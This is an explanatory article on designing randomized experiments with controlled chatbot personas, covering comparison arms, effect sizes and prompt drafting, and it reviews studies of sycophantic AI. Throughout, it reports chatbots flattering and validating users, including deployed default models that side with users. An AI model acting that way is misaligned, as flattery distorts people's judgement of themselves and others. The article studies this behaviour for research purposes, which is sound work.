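# Building controlled AI personas for randomized experiments on how AI influences people

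## What is a controlled AI persona, and what can an experiment with one show?

A controlled AI persona is a stable pattern of behaviour, such as agreeing with the user or writing formally, that researchers give a chatbot to measure how that behaviour affects people. They usually build two or more versions of the chatbot that differ in a single trait, then randomly assign each participant to one. Each condition that a participant can be assigned to is called an arm.

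In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on about 1,500 Americans. Each participant faced ten decisions, such as how much of three dollars to send to a stranger. They first indicated which way they were leaning, then were randomly assigned to talk with one of two chatbots, or with neither, before making their final choice. Both chatbots used the same OpenAI models and the same hidden instructions, except that one chatbot's instructions also encouraged it to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

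In this experiment, "sycophancy" mainly means raising more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, which the ordinary chatbot already did. After talking to it, people with opposite leanings made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who had no conversation. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart. The more sycophantic version weakened this convergence but still left people no further apart than they were without a chatbot.

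### Why chance has to do the assigning

Surveying people who already use chatbots is easier than running an experiment, but it may not show whether AI affects them. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily AI users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. The link remained after adjustment for age, income, education and social media use. But Perlis and colleagues write that their data fit equally well with depression leading people to use AI more, or with neither causing the other.

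People who seek out a chatbot differ from those who don't, often in ways that affect the outcome being studied. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of users of the character-chat platform Character.AI, found that people with smaller offline social networks were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using it. If these people also report lower well-being, the chatbot may not have contributed to it.

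Following the same people over time helps only partly. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had kept up intensive or intimate use reported lower well-being, and less time spent with other people in person accounted for much of the link. This is consistent with chatbots displacing friends, but the same pattern could appear if people lost touch with friends for an unrelated reason, felt worse and then turned to a chatbot. The data can't separate the two explanations because in-person contact was measured only in the second survey, alongside well-being. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two surveys cannot fully describe an influence that may run both ways.

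A little notation shows what goes wrong and how chance repairs it. Let Y be the outcome, say a person's rating of how sure they are that they were right in a quarrel. Each person has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the rating they would give after talking to a chatbot that sides with them, and Y(0), the rating they would give after talking to one that does not. Nobody can observe both for the same person at the same moment, so the effect on an individual stays hidden. What researchers can estimate is the average treatment effect,

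E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E stands for the average over everyone in the study population. Now write Z = 1 for people who met the first chatbot and Z = 0 for people who met the second. The gap that researchers observe between the two groups is the average effect on the people with Z = 1, plus this term:

E[Y(0) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0].

This term is the difference that would have existed even if both groups had talked to the second chatbot. When people pick their own chatbot, the term can be large, and it can be positive or negative. Statistical adjustment removes only the part that stems from things the researchers measured. If the researchers instead assign chatbots by coin flip, the groups differ beforehand only by chance. The term is then zero on average, and the chance differences shrink as the groups grow.

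Suppose that 800 people each describe a quarrel to a chatbot, 400 to each version, and then rate how sure they are that they were right on a scale from 1 to 7. The mean rating is 5.0 in the arm with the agreeing chatbot and 4.5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each arm. The estimated average treatment effect is 0.5 points. Dividing this by the standard deviation gives the effect size, d = 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33, which lets readers compare studies that used different scales. The standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(1/400 + 1/400), or about 0.106. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.21, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.71 points. To halve the interval's width, the researchers would need four times as many people.

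With an effect of this size, the ratings in the two arms overlap heavily. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the agreeing arm would give a higher rating than a random person from the other arm about 59 times in 100. The same average effect could come from everyone moving by half a point or from only a quarter of people moving by two points.

Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about the conditions that were assigned. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine combinations of chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation task for four weeks. They asked participants to talk for at least five minutes a day, but daily averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. People who talked longer were lonelier at the end, even after adjusting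 for how lonely they were at the start. Although the trial was randomized, this finding is observational because participants chose how long to talk.

Holding usage time constant brings back some of the self-selection that random assignment had removed. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with the text chatbot and 6.16 with the engaging voice, so someone who spent six minutes a day was a typical user of the engaging voice but an unusually keen user of text. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues point out that the small fall in loneliness across the whole sample could therefore reflect holidays or the season.

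### A treatment that the participant helps to write

In a drug trial everyone in an arm swallows the same pill. In a chatbot experiment no two participants read the same text, and part of the reason is what they themselves type. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, set this out formally. A conversation is a sequence of messages,

C = (A₀, R₁, A₁, R₂, …),

in which the A's come from the chatbot and the R's from the participant. The researchers control a policy, meaning the rule that turns the conversation so far into the chatbot's next message. They do not control the R's, and every later A depends on them.

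Fresh and Shin imagine a study of whether an uncivil chatbot changes attitudes to democratic institutions. The study assigns a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll to the uncivil chatbot. The therapist calms things down, and the transcript ends up fairly polite. The troll replies with an insult, and the exchange escalates. Their conversations differ for reasons that probably also shape what they think of democracy. A researcher who sorted the transcripts by rudeness and compared attitudes would largely be comparing trolls with therapists, which would bring back the self-selection that random assignment was meant to remove.

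So the random draw identifies the effect of being assigned to a policy, averaged over all the conversations that policy leads to. This is the right quantity for a company or regulator choosing between two systems, who wants to know what happens when people get one instead of the other. It is less direct evidence for a theory about incivility itself. Even the effect of assignment requires that the policy stay the same throughout the study. A chatbot that carried lessons from earlier participants into later conversations would break this condition, and a model that its developer updated halfway through might also break it.

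Researchers have three main ways to set the policy:

- Prompting means writing a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. The model itself stays as it was.
- Fine-tuning means training the model further, often on examples of the wanted behaviour. This changes its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that it behaves in the new way without instructions.
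- Steering means adding a direction, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations while it writes. A multiplier sets how strongly the trait comes out.

Whichever route researchers take, they build the assigned persona. This may differ from the delivered persona, which is how the chatbot behaved in the conversations, and either may differ from the perceived persona, which is how participants saw the chatbot.

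Conlon and Schwardmann measured how the chatbots actually behaved by having a language model list the arguments each chatbot raised in some 10,000 conversations. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the participant's leaning, and the more sycophantic one was 59 points more likely. Because these figures depend partly on what participants wrote, they also scored the chatbots' replies to 60 standard opening messages, and the figures were 23 and 66 points. The chatbots were thus 43 points apart at the first reply but only 30 points apart over whole conversations. What participants wrote may have made the chatbots more alike, but a longer conversation also has more room for arguments on both sides.

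Researchers need to measure separately how participants perceive a persona. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed for high sycophancy as far more sycophantic than those designed for low sycophancy (d = 2.32, about seven times the effect in the invented example). The difference was much larger for uncritical agreement (2.17) than for excitement (0.46), so participants were noticing more than general enthusiasm. Yet people do not always name the trait that researchers had in mind. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that participants often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair". A questionnaire about flattery directs attention to flattery, but people describing a chatbot in their own words may well see its agreement as good judgement.

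Researchers testing therapies and health programmes faced much the same problem decades ago and discussed it under the name "fidelity". Toomey, Hardeman and colleagues (2020) recount in *Focusing on fidelity* that psychotherapy researchers in the 1970s and 1980s asked whether therapists had delivered a treatment as intended. Later researchers added checks on whether patients understood the treatment (receipt) and used it in daily life (enactment). The same reason for checking applies to chatbots. An experiment may find no effect because the trait is harmless or because it never reached the participants, and any effect it does find may come from something unplanned in the delivery. Toomey and colleagues also urge trialists to examine the comparison arm as closely as the treatment arm. This mattered a good deal in the sycophancy experiment, because the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic too.

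### From hired actors to language models

Social psychologists have long given experimental subjects conversation partners who play a scripted character. These partners, called confederates, pose as fellow participants while following the experimenter's instructions. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, a group of confederates gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and Asch observed whether the one real participant went along. Confederates can respond to anything a participant does, but they need training and pay, drift from the script, and can each work in only one room at a time.

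Researchers who studied computers borrowed the idea and reversed the disguise. In a "Wizard of Oz" study, the participant believes a machine is answering, while a hidden human operator types or selects the replies. Designers could therefore test talking software before anyone could build it, though this took about as much labour as the earlier method.

Fixed vignettes solved the problem of scale because researchers can show them to thousands of people online. Everyone in an arm reads the same short scenario or printed reply, so the researchers know every word of the treatment in advance. But participants cannot ask a static text for clarification or have an exchange with it. *Recalibrating the Compass (2025)* makes this the main contrast with live language models, which can respond to a participant's objections.

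Live models respond to participants as a human confederate would, and can be used with as many people as a written vignette. Garvey and Blanchard (2025), in *Generative AI as a Research Confederate*, call them confederates too. The setup is now fairly ordinary. Banks, Stromer-Galley and colleagues (2026), in *DiSCoKit*, describe an open-source toolkit in which survey software randomly assigns each participant to a condition and passes that condition to a small program. The program selects the matching system prompt, opens a chat window inside the questionnaire and stores every message with the participant's code, the condition and the time. Banks and colleagues warn that system prompts are "not guaranteed controls", because a model's behaviour can vary between sessions and its built-in safeguards may conflict with the instructions. They accept that variability for the sake of a more lifelike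 conversation, and keep the full log so that researchers can check whether the chatbot behaved as intended.

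## What should the persona be compared with?

A randomized experiment measures the difference between arms, so the result depends on the comparison arm as much as on the persona. In the invented quarrel study, people rate from 1 to 7 how sure they are that they were right, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. Suppose that people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot average 5.0. The table lists six possible comparison arms, each with an invented mean.

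| Comparison arm | Question that the difference answers | Mean | Sycophantic arm minus this arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite persona, which challenges the user | How far apart do two contrary chatbots leave people? | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Neutral persona, which takes no side | What does active agreement add? | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Default model | What would happen if the existing product became more sycophantic? | 4.8 | 0.2 |
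| Chat on an unrelated topic | What does discussing the quarrel with this chatbot do, beyond chatting as such? | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| No chat | What does using this chatbot do, compared with thinking alone? | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Human adviser | What happens if this chatbot takes a person's place? | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The sycophantic chatbot is the same in every row, but its "effect" ranges from 0.2 to 1.0 points depending on what it is compared with. Each of the six figures is correct for its own comparison, but it is a mistake to quote it as the result of a different one.

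The first row invites that mistake most, because both chatbots contribute to the gap:

(sycophantic − challenging) = (sycophantic − neutral) + (neutral − challenging)

1.0 = 0.6 + 0.4

Agreement accounts for 0.6 points here and criticism for the other 0.4. If the neutral arm had averaged 4.9, agreement would have accounted for 0.1 points and criticism for 0.9, so nearly all of the apparent effect of sycophancy would have come from the challenging chatbot. If the neutral arm had averaged 5.1, the effect of agreement would have been negative. Researchers who run only the sycophantic and challenging arms cannot distinguish these cases, however many people they recruit.

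Sample size, however, favors comparison with the challenging chatbot. As a rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level. The contrast with the challenging chatbot has d = 1.0/1.5 = 0.67 and needs 36 people per arm. The contrast with the neutral chatbot needs 100, and the contrast with the default model needs 900. Researchers can therefore use an opposite persona to test with relatively few people whether a chatbot's stance matters at all, but they will learn little about how much of the difference is due to agreement.

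Adding arms also raises the risk of a false positive. Four arms allow six pairwise comparisons, and if none of the chatbots had any effect, the chance that at least one comparison would look significant at the 5% level is about 20%. Researchers can limit this risk by naming the main comparison in advance and setting a stricter threshold for the rest.

### Approval against disapproval

In three experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic persona, which validated what the user had done, with an opposite persona, which disapproved of it. In study 2a, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum whose readers vote on who was in the wrong. The readers had blamed the poster, but OpenAI's model GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Some participants read GPT-4o's favourable reply, and the others read a version that GPT-4o had rewritten to argue the readers'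 verdict in the same style. Study 2b repeated this with 801 people and varied whether they believed that a human or an AI had written the reply. In study 3, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a live chatbot for eight turns.

Participants in the sycophantic arms felt more in the right, by 2.07, 1.55 and 1.03 points on a 7-point scale in studies 2a, 2b and 3. They were also less willing to repair the relationship by apologising, making things better or changing something about themselves, by 1.34, 1.04 and 0.49 points. Cheng and colleagues found an apology or an admission of fault in 50% of the messages that participants in the sycophantic arm wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with 75% in the disapproving arm.

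The live experiment comes closest to ordinary use, but its comparison arm is the hardest to interpret. Cheng and colleagues give both system prompts in full, and these differ only in the stance they prescribe. They instructed the sycophantic chatbot to respond as someone who finds the user's actions "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the "non-sycophantic" chatbot to respond as someone who finds them "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They told both to use a polite and empathic tone and not to suggest any action unless the user asked about one. This matching is a strength because neither chatbot was instructed to be ruder or pushier than the other.

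But the second chatbot's verdict was fixed before the participant typed anything. Cheng and colleagues chose morally ambiguous conflicts, in which reasonable arguments could support either side. The second chatbot presumably condemned some people who had done little wrong, and the other chatbot presumably supported some who had acted well.

The 1.03 points are the difference between people whom a chatbot told they were right and people whom a chatbot told they were wrong. Flattery may have raised the first group's confidence, or condemnation may have lowered the second group's. We can't tell which, because participants rated themselves only after the conversation. The result for repair is ambiguous in the same way. Willingness to repair was 0.49 points lower in the first group, but sycophancy may have lowered it there or disapproval may have raised it in the second group.

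Cheng and colleagues also express each difference in feeling right as a percentage of the disapproving arm's mean (62%, 43% and 25%), which lets us calculate the means. They are about 5.3, 5.1 and 5.2 in the sycophantic arms and 3.3, 3.6 and 4.2 in the disapproving arms. The effect halves between the first experiment and the third almost entirely because the disapproving arm's mean rises. Perhaps people resist condemnation more when it concerns something they really did than when they are playing the part of a stranger. The real conflicts were probably also less clear-cut than the Reddit ones.

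The two vignette studies are easier to defend on this point. If sycophancy means affirming people more than the case warrants, the natural comparison is a reply that gives the verdict the case deserves. In the vignettes, the Reddit vote stands in for that verdict, though imperfectly, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, because voters have their own norms and biases. In the live study, nobody had established who was right. A chatbot told to weigh both sides and state its honest conclusion would have been closer to good advice, but it would sometimes have agreed with the user, which would have narrowed the gap between the arms.

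Even so, the live result is not trivial. It shows that people accept a chatbot's verdict about their own lives after a single conversation, whether or not the verdict favors them. Deployed models endorsed users' actions about as often as the sycophantic chatbot did, so the sycophantic arm is the more realistic of the two. But the design cannot show how far that arm moved people from where they would otherwise have been.

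### A chatbot that takes no side

Cheng and colleagues list the lack of a neutral arm among their limitations and explain that they didn't include one because people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Suppose a user writes, "I'm skipping my sister's wedding. How do I tell my parents?" A reply that offers only tips on wording expresses no judgement, but the user may take it as approval because it doesn't question the decision.

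Even trained readers struggle to identify neutral replies. Cheng and colleagues had two annotators sort model replies into four groups: disapproving, openly approving, implicitly approving and neutral. The annotators agreed on only 49% of the replies. When the choice was just between disapproval and open approval, they agreed on 84%. A neutral arm may therefore be slightly sycophantic, in which case comparing it with the sycophantic arm understates the effect of sycophancy.

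In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) created a neutral chatbot by editing approval out of its replies. They define sycophancy as active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning. All their chatbots ran on GPT-4o with identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. The sycophantic chatbot used a single prompt. For the neutral one, the model first wrote a reply without any instruction about stance, and a second call to a language model then removed any remaining validating language. The challenging chatbot used the neutral prompt plus a hidden earlier exchange in which a user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions. The weakness of this procedure is that the neutral replies went through an editing step that the sycophantic replies skipped, so the two arms would also differ in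 anything else the edit changed, such as length or warmth.

Compared with this neutral chatbot, sycophancy affected how people saw the chatbot more than how they saw others. In an experiment with 391 people who each discussed a personal situation, participants rated the sycophantic version higher on emotional support (d = 0.54) and on support for their self-esteem (d = 0.73), with no significant difference in practical information. Another 592 people had the same kind of conversation and then thought about raising the matter with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26).

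The longest experiment had 1,364 participants in four arms: sycophantic, neutral, challenging and no AI. Those in the three chatbot arms had twelve conversations over three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote the topics around questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because the three chatbots would differ most on these. Compared with the neutral arm, people in the sycophantic arm came closer to preferring the chatbot's advice to that of friends and family (d = 0.19). They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale (d = 0.20). They did not spend measurably less time with other people or feel measurably less understood by them.

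These effects are small and imprecisely estimated. If the four arms were about equal in size, each had about 340 people, and a simple comparison would give d = 0.20 a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.35. Ibrahim and colleagues also preregistered the satisfaction measure as exploratory. Still, both effects are differences from a chatbot that took no side, so criticism in the other arm cannot have produced them.

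This experiment also provides a real example of the arithmetic above. After their conversations, people in the sycophantic arm felt more certain of their views than people in the challenging arm, but not significantly more certain than people in the neutral arm. Without the neutral arm, Ibrahim and colleagues would probably have reported that sycophancy makes people more certain. The comparison with the neutral arm suggests that the challenging chatbot caused much of the gap. However, a non-significant difference doesn't rule out a small effect, and in the earlier experiment with 391 people, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot higher than the neutral one for giving them confidence and clarity about their next steps (d = 0.39).

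Ibrahim and colleagues ran an additional experiment with 1,099 people to test whether social satisfaction might have dropped because talking through conflicts with a flatterer makes people think worse of everyone else involved. After one conversation about a conflict, participants blamed the other person no more with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one, and they were no less inclined to take that person's perspective.

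### The default model and no chatbot at all

The default model is the right comparison when a company wants to know how a planned new version of its chatbot differs from the current one. It is a poor stand-in for "no treatment", though, because default models already tend to side with the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats the default model as a condition with its own predicted effects. In the study, 557 people played a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which the player has to discover a hidden rule. Some arms gave feedback that confirmed or disconfirmed the player's guess, and another used an unmodified GPT. Batista and Griffiths predicted that the unmodified chatbot would raise people's confidence, and that fewer people would find the rule with it than with disconfirming feedback.

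Running a model "as shipped" inside a survey also takes some adjustment, so "default-like" is a fair name for such an arm. Conlon and Schwardmann wrote a baseline prompt that imitated the style of consumer products such as ChatGPT, but also told the model that it was talking to a research participant and asked for short replies. With both additions, 64.3% of the arguments in the model's first replies supported the user's leaning. The share was 62.0% without the sentence about research and 62.3% without the request for short replies, although removing that request lengthened the replies from 40 to 84 words.

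Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment shows what a no-chat arm adds. Each of the 1,510 participants made ten decisions, three or four each with no chat, with the default-like chatbot and with the more sycophantic one. The decisions came from a pool of 30 tasks, ranging from stock-market forecasts to contributions to a shared pot. They define "divergence" as the gap in average final choices between people who first leaned towards a higher choice and people who first leaned towards a lower one, measured in standard deviations of the no-chat choices.

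After talking to the default-like chatbot, people who had leaned high chose 0.113 standard deviations lower than similar people without a chat, and people who had leaned low chose 0.103 higher. Together these shifts make up the convergence of 0.22, or 0.216 before rounding. The more sycophantic chatbot changed the gap by only −0.033, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The contrast between the two chatbots follows by subtraction:

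−0.033 − (−0.216) = +0.183

If Conlon and Schwardmann had left out the no-chat arm, their main result would have been that sycophancy leaves people with opposite leanings 0.18 standard deviations further apart. That is true, but many readers would have concluded from it that sycophantic AI advice polarises people, which is false for these tasks.

Why would a slanted adviser bring people together? Conlon and Schwardmann propose that users expect the slant and correct for it. A stripped-down version of the idea fits in one line. Let s be the chatbot's honest information about the best choice, b the amount by which it shades its advice towards the user's side, and b* the amount of shading that the user expects. The user hears s + b, subtracts b* and is left with

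s + (b − b*).

If the chatbot flatters exactly as much as the user expects, the bracket is zero and only the information remains, so people with different starting points move towards the same answer. If it flatters more, the excess pushes each user back towards his or her own side. This fits the weaker convergence with the more sycophantic chatbot. It also fits the finding that people who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than less frequent users, presumably because they had a better idea of what to discount. If this account is right, participants' expectations are part of the comparison, and the same persona will have a different effect on people who are used to a different default.

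A no-chat arm has the drawback that it doesn't control for thinking time. Participants with a chatbot spent about three minutes discussing each decision, while those without one chose immediately, so extra thinking time could explain some of the convergence. Conlon and Schwardmann found no more convergence among people who chatted for longer, but they found more in conversations where the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more facts. In tasks with a correct answer, the default-like chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. These results suggest that information, rather than extra thinking time, drove the convergence, but the evidence from conversation length and content is correlational because participants helped to determine both.

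In an experiment lasting several weeks, the groups can also become less alike if a demanding arm loses different kinds of people than an undemanding one. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people in the chatbot arms had twelve sessions to complete, while those in the no-AI arm had only the first and last surveys. In the chatbot arms, 15.7% did not finish every session, and in the no-AI arm, 10% missed a survey. Because the no-AI arm had only those two surveys, it also could not serve as a comparison for anything measured weekly, including the preference for AI advice. The result for that preference therefore compares the chatbots with each other, not with three weeks of no chatbot.

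### A chat about pets, or a human adviser

Researchers can equalise time and effort by giving the comparison group a conversation about something else. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, did this in three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the groups in the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, one with a chatbot told to validate their perspective, and one with a chatbot told to question it. The fourth group talked about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their agreement with gun control, and their certainty about it, before and after the conversation.

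The pet conversation reproduces much of what comes with being in a chatbot study, such as typing, novelty and answering the same question twice, but leaves out the topic being studied. This comparison lets researchers estimate the effects of the validating and challenging chatbots separately instead of only their sum. Rathje and colleagues report that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeable chatbots made them less so. A second experiment with 1,019 people extended the design to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, using GPT-5.

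In their third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues used comparison arms to separate the effects of the persona's components. They dropped the uninstructed chatbot and split the sycophantic and disagreeable arms in two. One half of each supplied facts about the topic, and the other half only validated or only disagreed. One-sided facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation. With only two arms, the researchers would have attributed both effects to sycophancy as a whole.

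A human adviser is the hardest comparison to build, because people differ from chatbots in what they say, how fast they say it and what the listener already thinks of them. In study 2b, Cheng and colleagues isolated the last of these differences by giving every participant an AI-written reply but leading some to believe that a person had written it. The supposed author made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, so flattery still influenced those who believed it came from a machine. Participants did rate the supposed human higher on every measure of quality and trust, including by 1.09 points on moral trust.

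That comparison tests the effect of labels, not whether a friend would have flattered participants or influenced them more. Ibrahim and colleagues approached this question by asking 228 people what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem, either with someone close to them or with an AI system. People wanted far more emotional support from humans (d = 0.77) and about the same amount of practical information from both. These are only expectations, since nobody received any advice. To find out what happens when a chatbot replaces a confidant, researchers would have to assign some participants to talk to a real person, but the two arms would then differ in much more than sycophancy.

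### How much of the disagreement is real?

Cheng and colleagues and Rathje and colleagues describe sycophantic AI as a danger to people's judgement, while Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that today's AI advice tends to improve it. Part of this disagreement disappears when the same comparison is made across the studies. In all three sets of experiments, people who talked to a more affirming chatbot ended up closer to their own side than people who talked to a less affirming one. Conlon and Schwardmann's favorable result comes from comparing a default-like chatbot with no chatbot, which, as they point out, Cheng and colleagues never did. If a no-chat group in the live study had averaged 5.2 on feeling right, the whole difference between the two chatbot groups would have come from the disapproving chatbot, whereas an average of 4.2 would have meant it all came from the sycophantic one.

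The studies also measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues asked people how right they felt, while Conlon and Schwardmann measured the distance between two groups' choices. These outcomes can move independently. The default-like chatbot made people more confident that they had chosen well, while bringing the two groups' choices closer together.

Much the same goes for the finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that sycophancy did not increase blame. Their study differed from that of Cheng and colleagues in two ways, so the result may not be a failure to replicate. The comparison chatbot was neutral instead of disapproving, and the study asked participants about the other person's fault instead of their own. People can feel that they acted reasonably without thinking that the other person behaved badly. Finding out which change mattered would require a single experiment that asks both questions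 in sycophantic, neutral and disapproving arms.

The conflict between Rathje and colleagues and Conlon and Schwardmann is harder to explain, and differences in their comparison arms probably account for little of it. Rathje and colleagues found more extreme attitudes after sycophantic conversations, while in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks the more sycophantic chatbot left the gap between opposite-leaning people about where it was without a chat. These outcomes are closely related, since opposing camps that both become more extreme also move further apart. Both teams instructed a chatbot to back the user, and both had a group that did not discuss the topic with an AI.

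The tasks are the more likely cause. Someone deciding how much to put into a stock fund may never have thought about it and can learn something from even a biased adviser, whereas most Americans have heard the arguments about gun control many times. Conlon and Schwardmann's results count against the simplest version of this explanation, because convergence was about as strong in tasks without a correct answer as in tasks with one, and about as strong in moral tasks as in others. They suspect that identity matters more and warn that sycophancy may do more to confirm people's views in "identity-laden" domains. Few of their 30 tasks involve party loyalty. The strength of the persona could also be the cause, because a prompt that helps people "feel confident" in a leaning may produce milder flattery than one that tells the model to validate and affirm. Repeating Conlon and Schwardmann's three-arm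 experiment on gun control, with their prompts unchanged, would help to separate the two explanations.

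## How is a persona built with a prompt?

A system prompt is the easiest way to give a chatbot a persona. Researchers can write it in ordinary language, it needs no training data, and it works with commercial models whose weights they cannot change. Blanchard, Duani and colleagues explain in *New Tools, New Rules* (2025) that the prompt is more text for the model to take into account when it predicts its next words. The model also takes the participant's messages into account, so the researchers' instructions are never the only influence on a reply.

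### From a trait to a pair of prompts

An instruction such as "be sycophantic" doesn't specify what counts as sycophancy. Becker, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Using customized, conversational AI agents in leadership and management research*, warn that a model may interpret a short directive like "act like a charismatic leader" differently from one participant to the next. In their experiment, 172 people wrote a social media post with advice from an AI "leader". The researchers broke charisma down into nine verbal techniques that earlier leadership research had catalogued, including metaphors, contrasts and three-part lists. One prompt told the model to use these techniques, and the other told it to avoid them as far as possible and to be logical, neutral and structured.

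Both prompts also contained behavioural guidelines and a suggested course for the conversation. Becker and colleagues made sure the non-charismatic leader still came across as rational and positive, so that they weren't comparing a good leader with a bad one. Participants sent only 3.3 messages on average, but they rated the charismatic version clearly higher on charisma (d = 0.88).

Listing behaviours makes the persona easier to check, because two readers of a transcript can more easily agree on whether it contains a metaphor than on whether the persona is charismatic. It also limits the claim to those nine techniques, since a different list might have produced a different "charisma".

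With the behaviours settled, researchers can write the prompt in two blocks. One is identical in every arm and covers the task, tone, format, length and safety rules. The other contains the trait and nothing else. For the invented study of quarrels, the shared block might read:

> You are an adviser. The user will describe a quarrel with someone they know. Discuss only this quarrel. Use a warm, polite tone. Write one paragraph of 70 to 90 words and end with one question. If the user mentions self-harm or violence, leave this role and show the support message.

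The table gives two drafts of the block that differs.

| Arm | First draft | Revised after a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing adviser | Be supportive and make the user feel understood. | In every reply, say that what the user did was reasonable and give two reasons for this, drawn from what they wrote. If they ask whether they were wrong, say no. |
| Neutral adviser | Stay neutral and do not take sides. | In every reply, give one reason that supports the user and one that supports the other person, drawn from what they wrote. Do not say who was right. If they ask whether they were wrong, say that it depends on how they weigh the two reasons. |

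A pilot would probably show that the first draft varies the model's warmth instead of whether it agrees with the participant. A model told to be supportive often sympathises without agreeing. For example, it says that the quarrel sounds painful, then explains how the other person may have felt. A model told not to take sides may answer "Was I wrong?" by saying that it can't judge. Participants would then get a warm adviser in one arm and an evasive one in the other, so any difference in their ratings could come from the warmth.

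The revised blocks prescribe behavior that a reader can see in a transcript. Both require two reasons per reply, because Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts, more than validation, made people's attitudes more extreme. If the agreeing adviser gave more reasons than the neutral one, the arms would differ in the amount of argument as well as its direction. The arms still differ in two ways, because the agreeing adviser gives a verdict and also leaves out the other side. Separating the effects of these differences would require a third arm in which the adviser gives the verdict and a reason on each side.

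More detail in the prompt usually helps, up to a point. Becker and colleagues recommend including many example replies, but long prompts cost more and slow the chatbot down. When they supplied whole academic papers as background, the model sometimes answered only from the papers, without using its general knowledge.

### Pilot, revise, freeze

A study of amateur chatbot designers suggests that even a careful author needs to pilot a prompt rather than judge it by reading it, although the study's measurements are indirect. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write a system prompt for a chatbot that gives emotional support, then to predict how strongly the prompt would bring out various traits. The predictions differed significantly from the measured levels for 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed. People expected more empathy (d = 0.74),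 encouragement (d = 1.19) and honesty (d = 1.06) than the measurements showed, and less sycophancy (d = 0.42).

However, Karny and colleagues scored the prompts, not the chatbots' replies. They ran each prompt through a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and measured how far its internal activations at the end of the prompt pointed in a direction associated with each trait. They set the ends of each scale using prompts another model had written to be as extreme as possible, so a prompt that most people would call very empathetic could still get a middling score. They acknowledge that their way of converting people's ratings may have exaggerated the errors.

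People's predictions correlated with the scores on all 15 traits (r = 0.68 for empathy), so they could tell fairly well which prompts would be more empathetic than others. If the scales can be trusted, people were worse at judging how much of a trait a prompt would produce. That is still a reason to pilot the prompts, because an experiment on sycophancy depends on how much sycophancy differs between its two arms.

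Pilots can start with simulated users, which are language models instructed to play participants. Researchers can cheaply run hundreds of them and make some rude, evasive or distressed. Real people are still necessary because they notice different problems. When Banks and colleagues piloted a chatbot that helped people write a poem in five minutes, their first model was too slow for the task and its repetition annoyed testers. They switched models and told the new one to give shorter answers.

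Small pilots can easily miss occasional failures. Banks and colleagues wanted their chatbot to make a deliberate mistake, which was to put words in Japanese script into one pair of lines in an English poem. It failed to behave as intended in 1 of 15 trial sessions and in 16 of 218 sessions of the main study, or about 7% in both. With a failure rate of 16/218, the chance that 15 sessions would contain no failure at all is

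(1 − 16/218)¹⁵ ≈ 0.32.

So in about a third of pilots of that size, the prompt would have appeared to work every time. A pilot needs about 40 sessions to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

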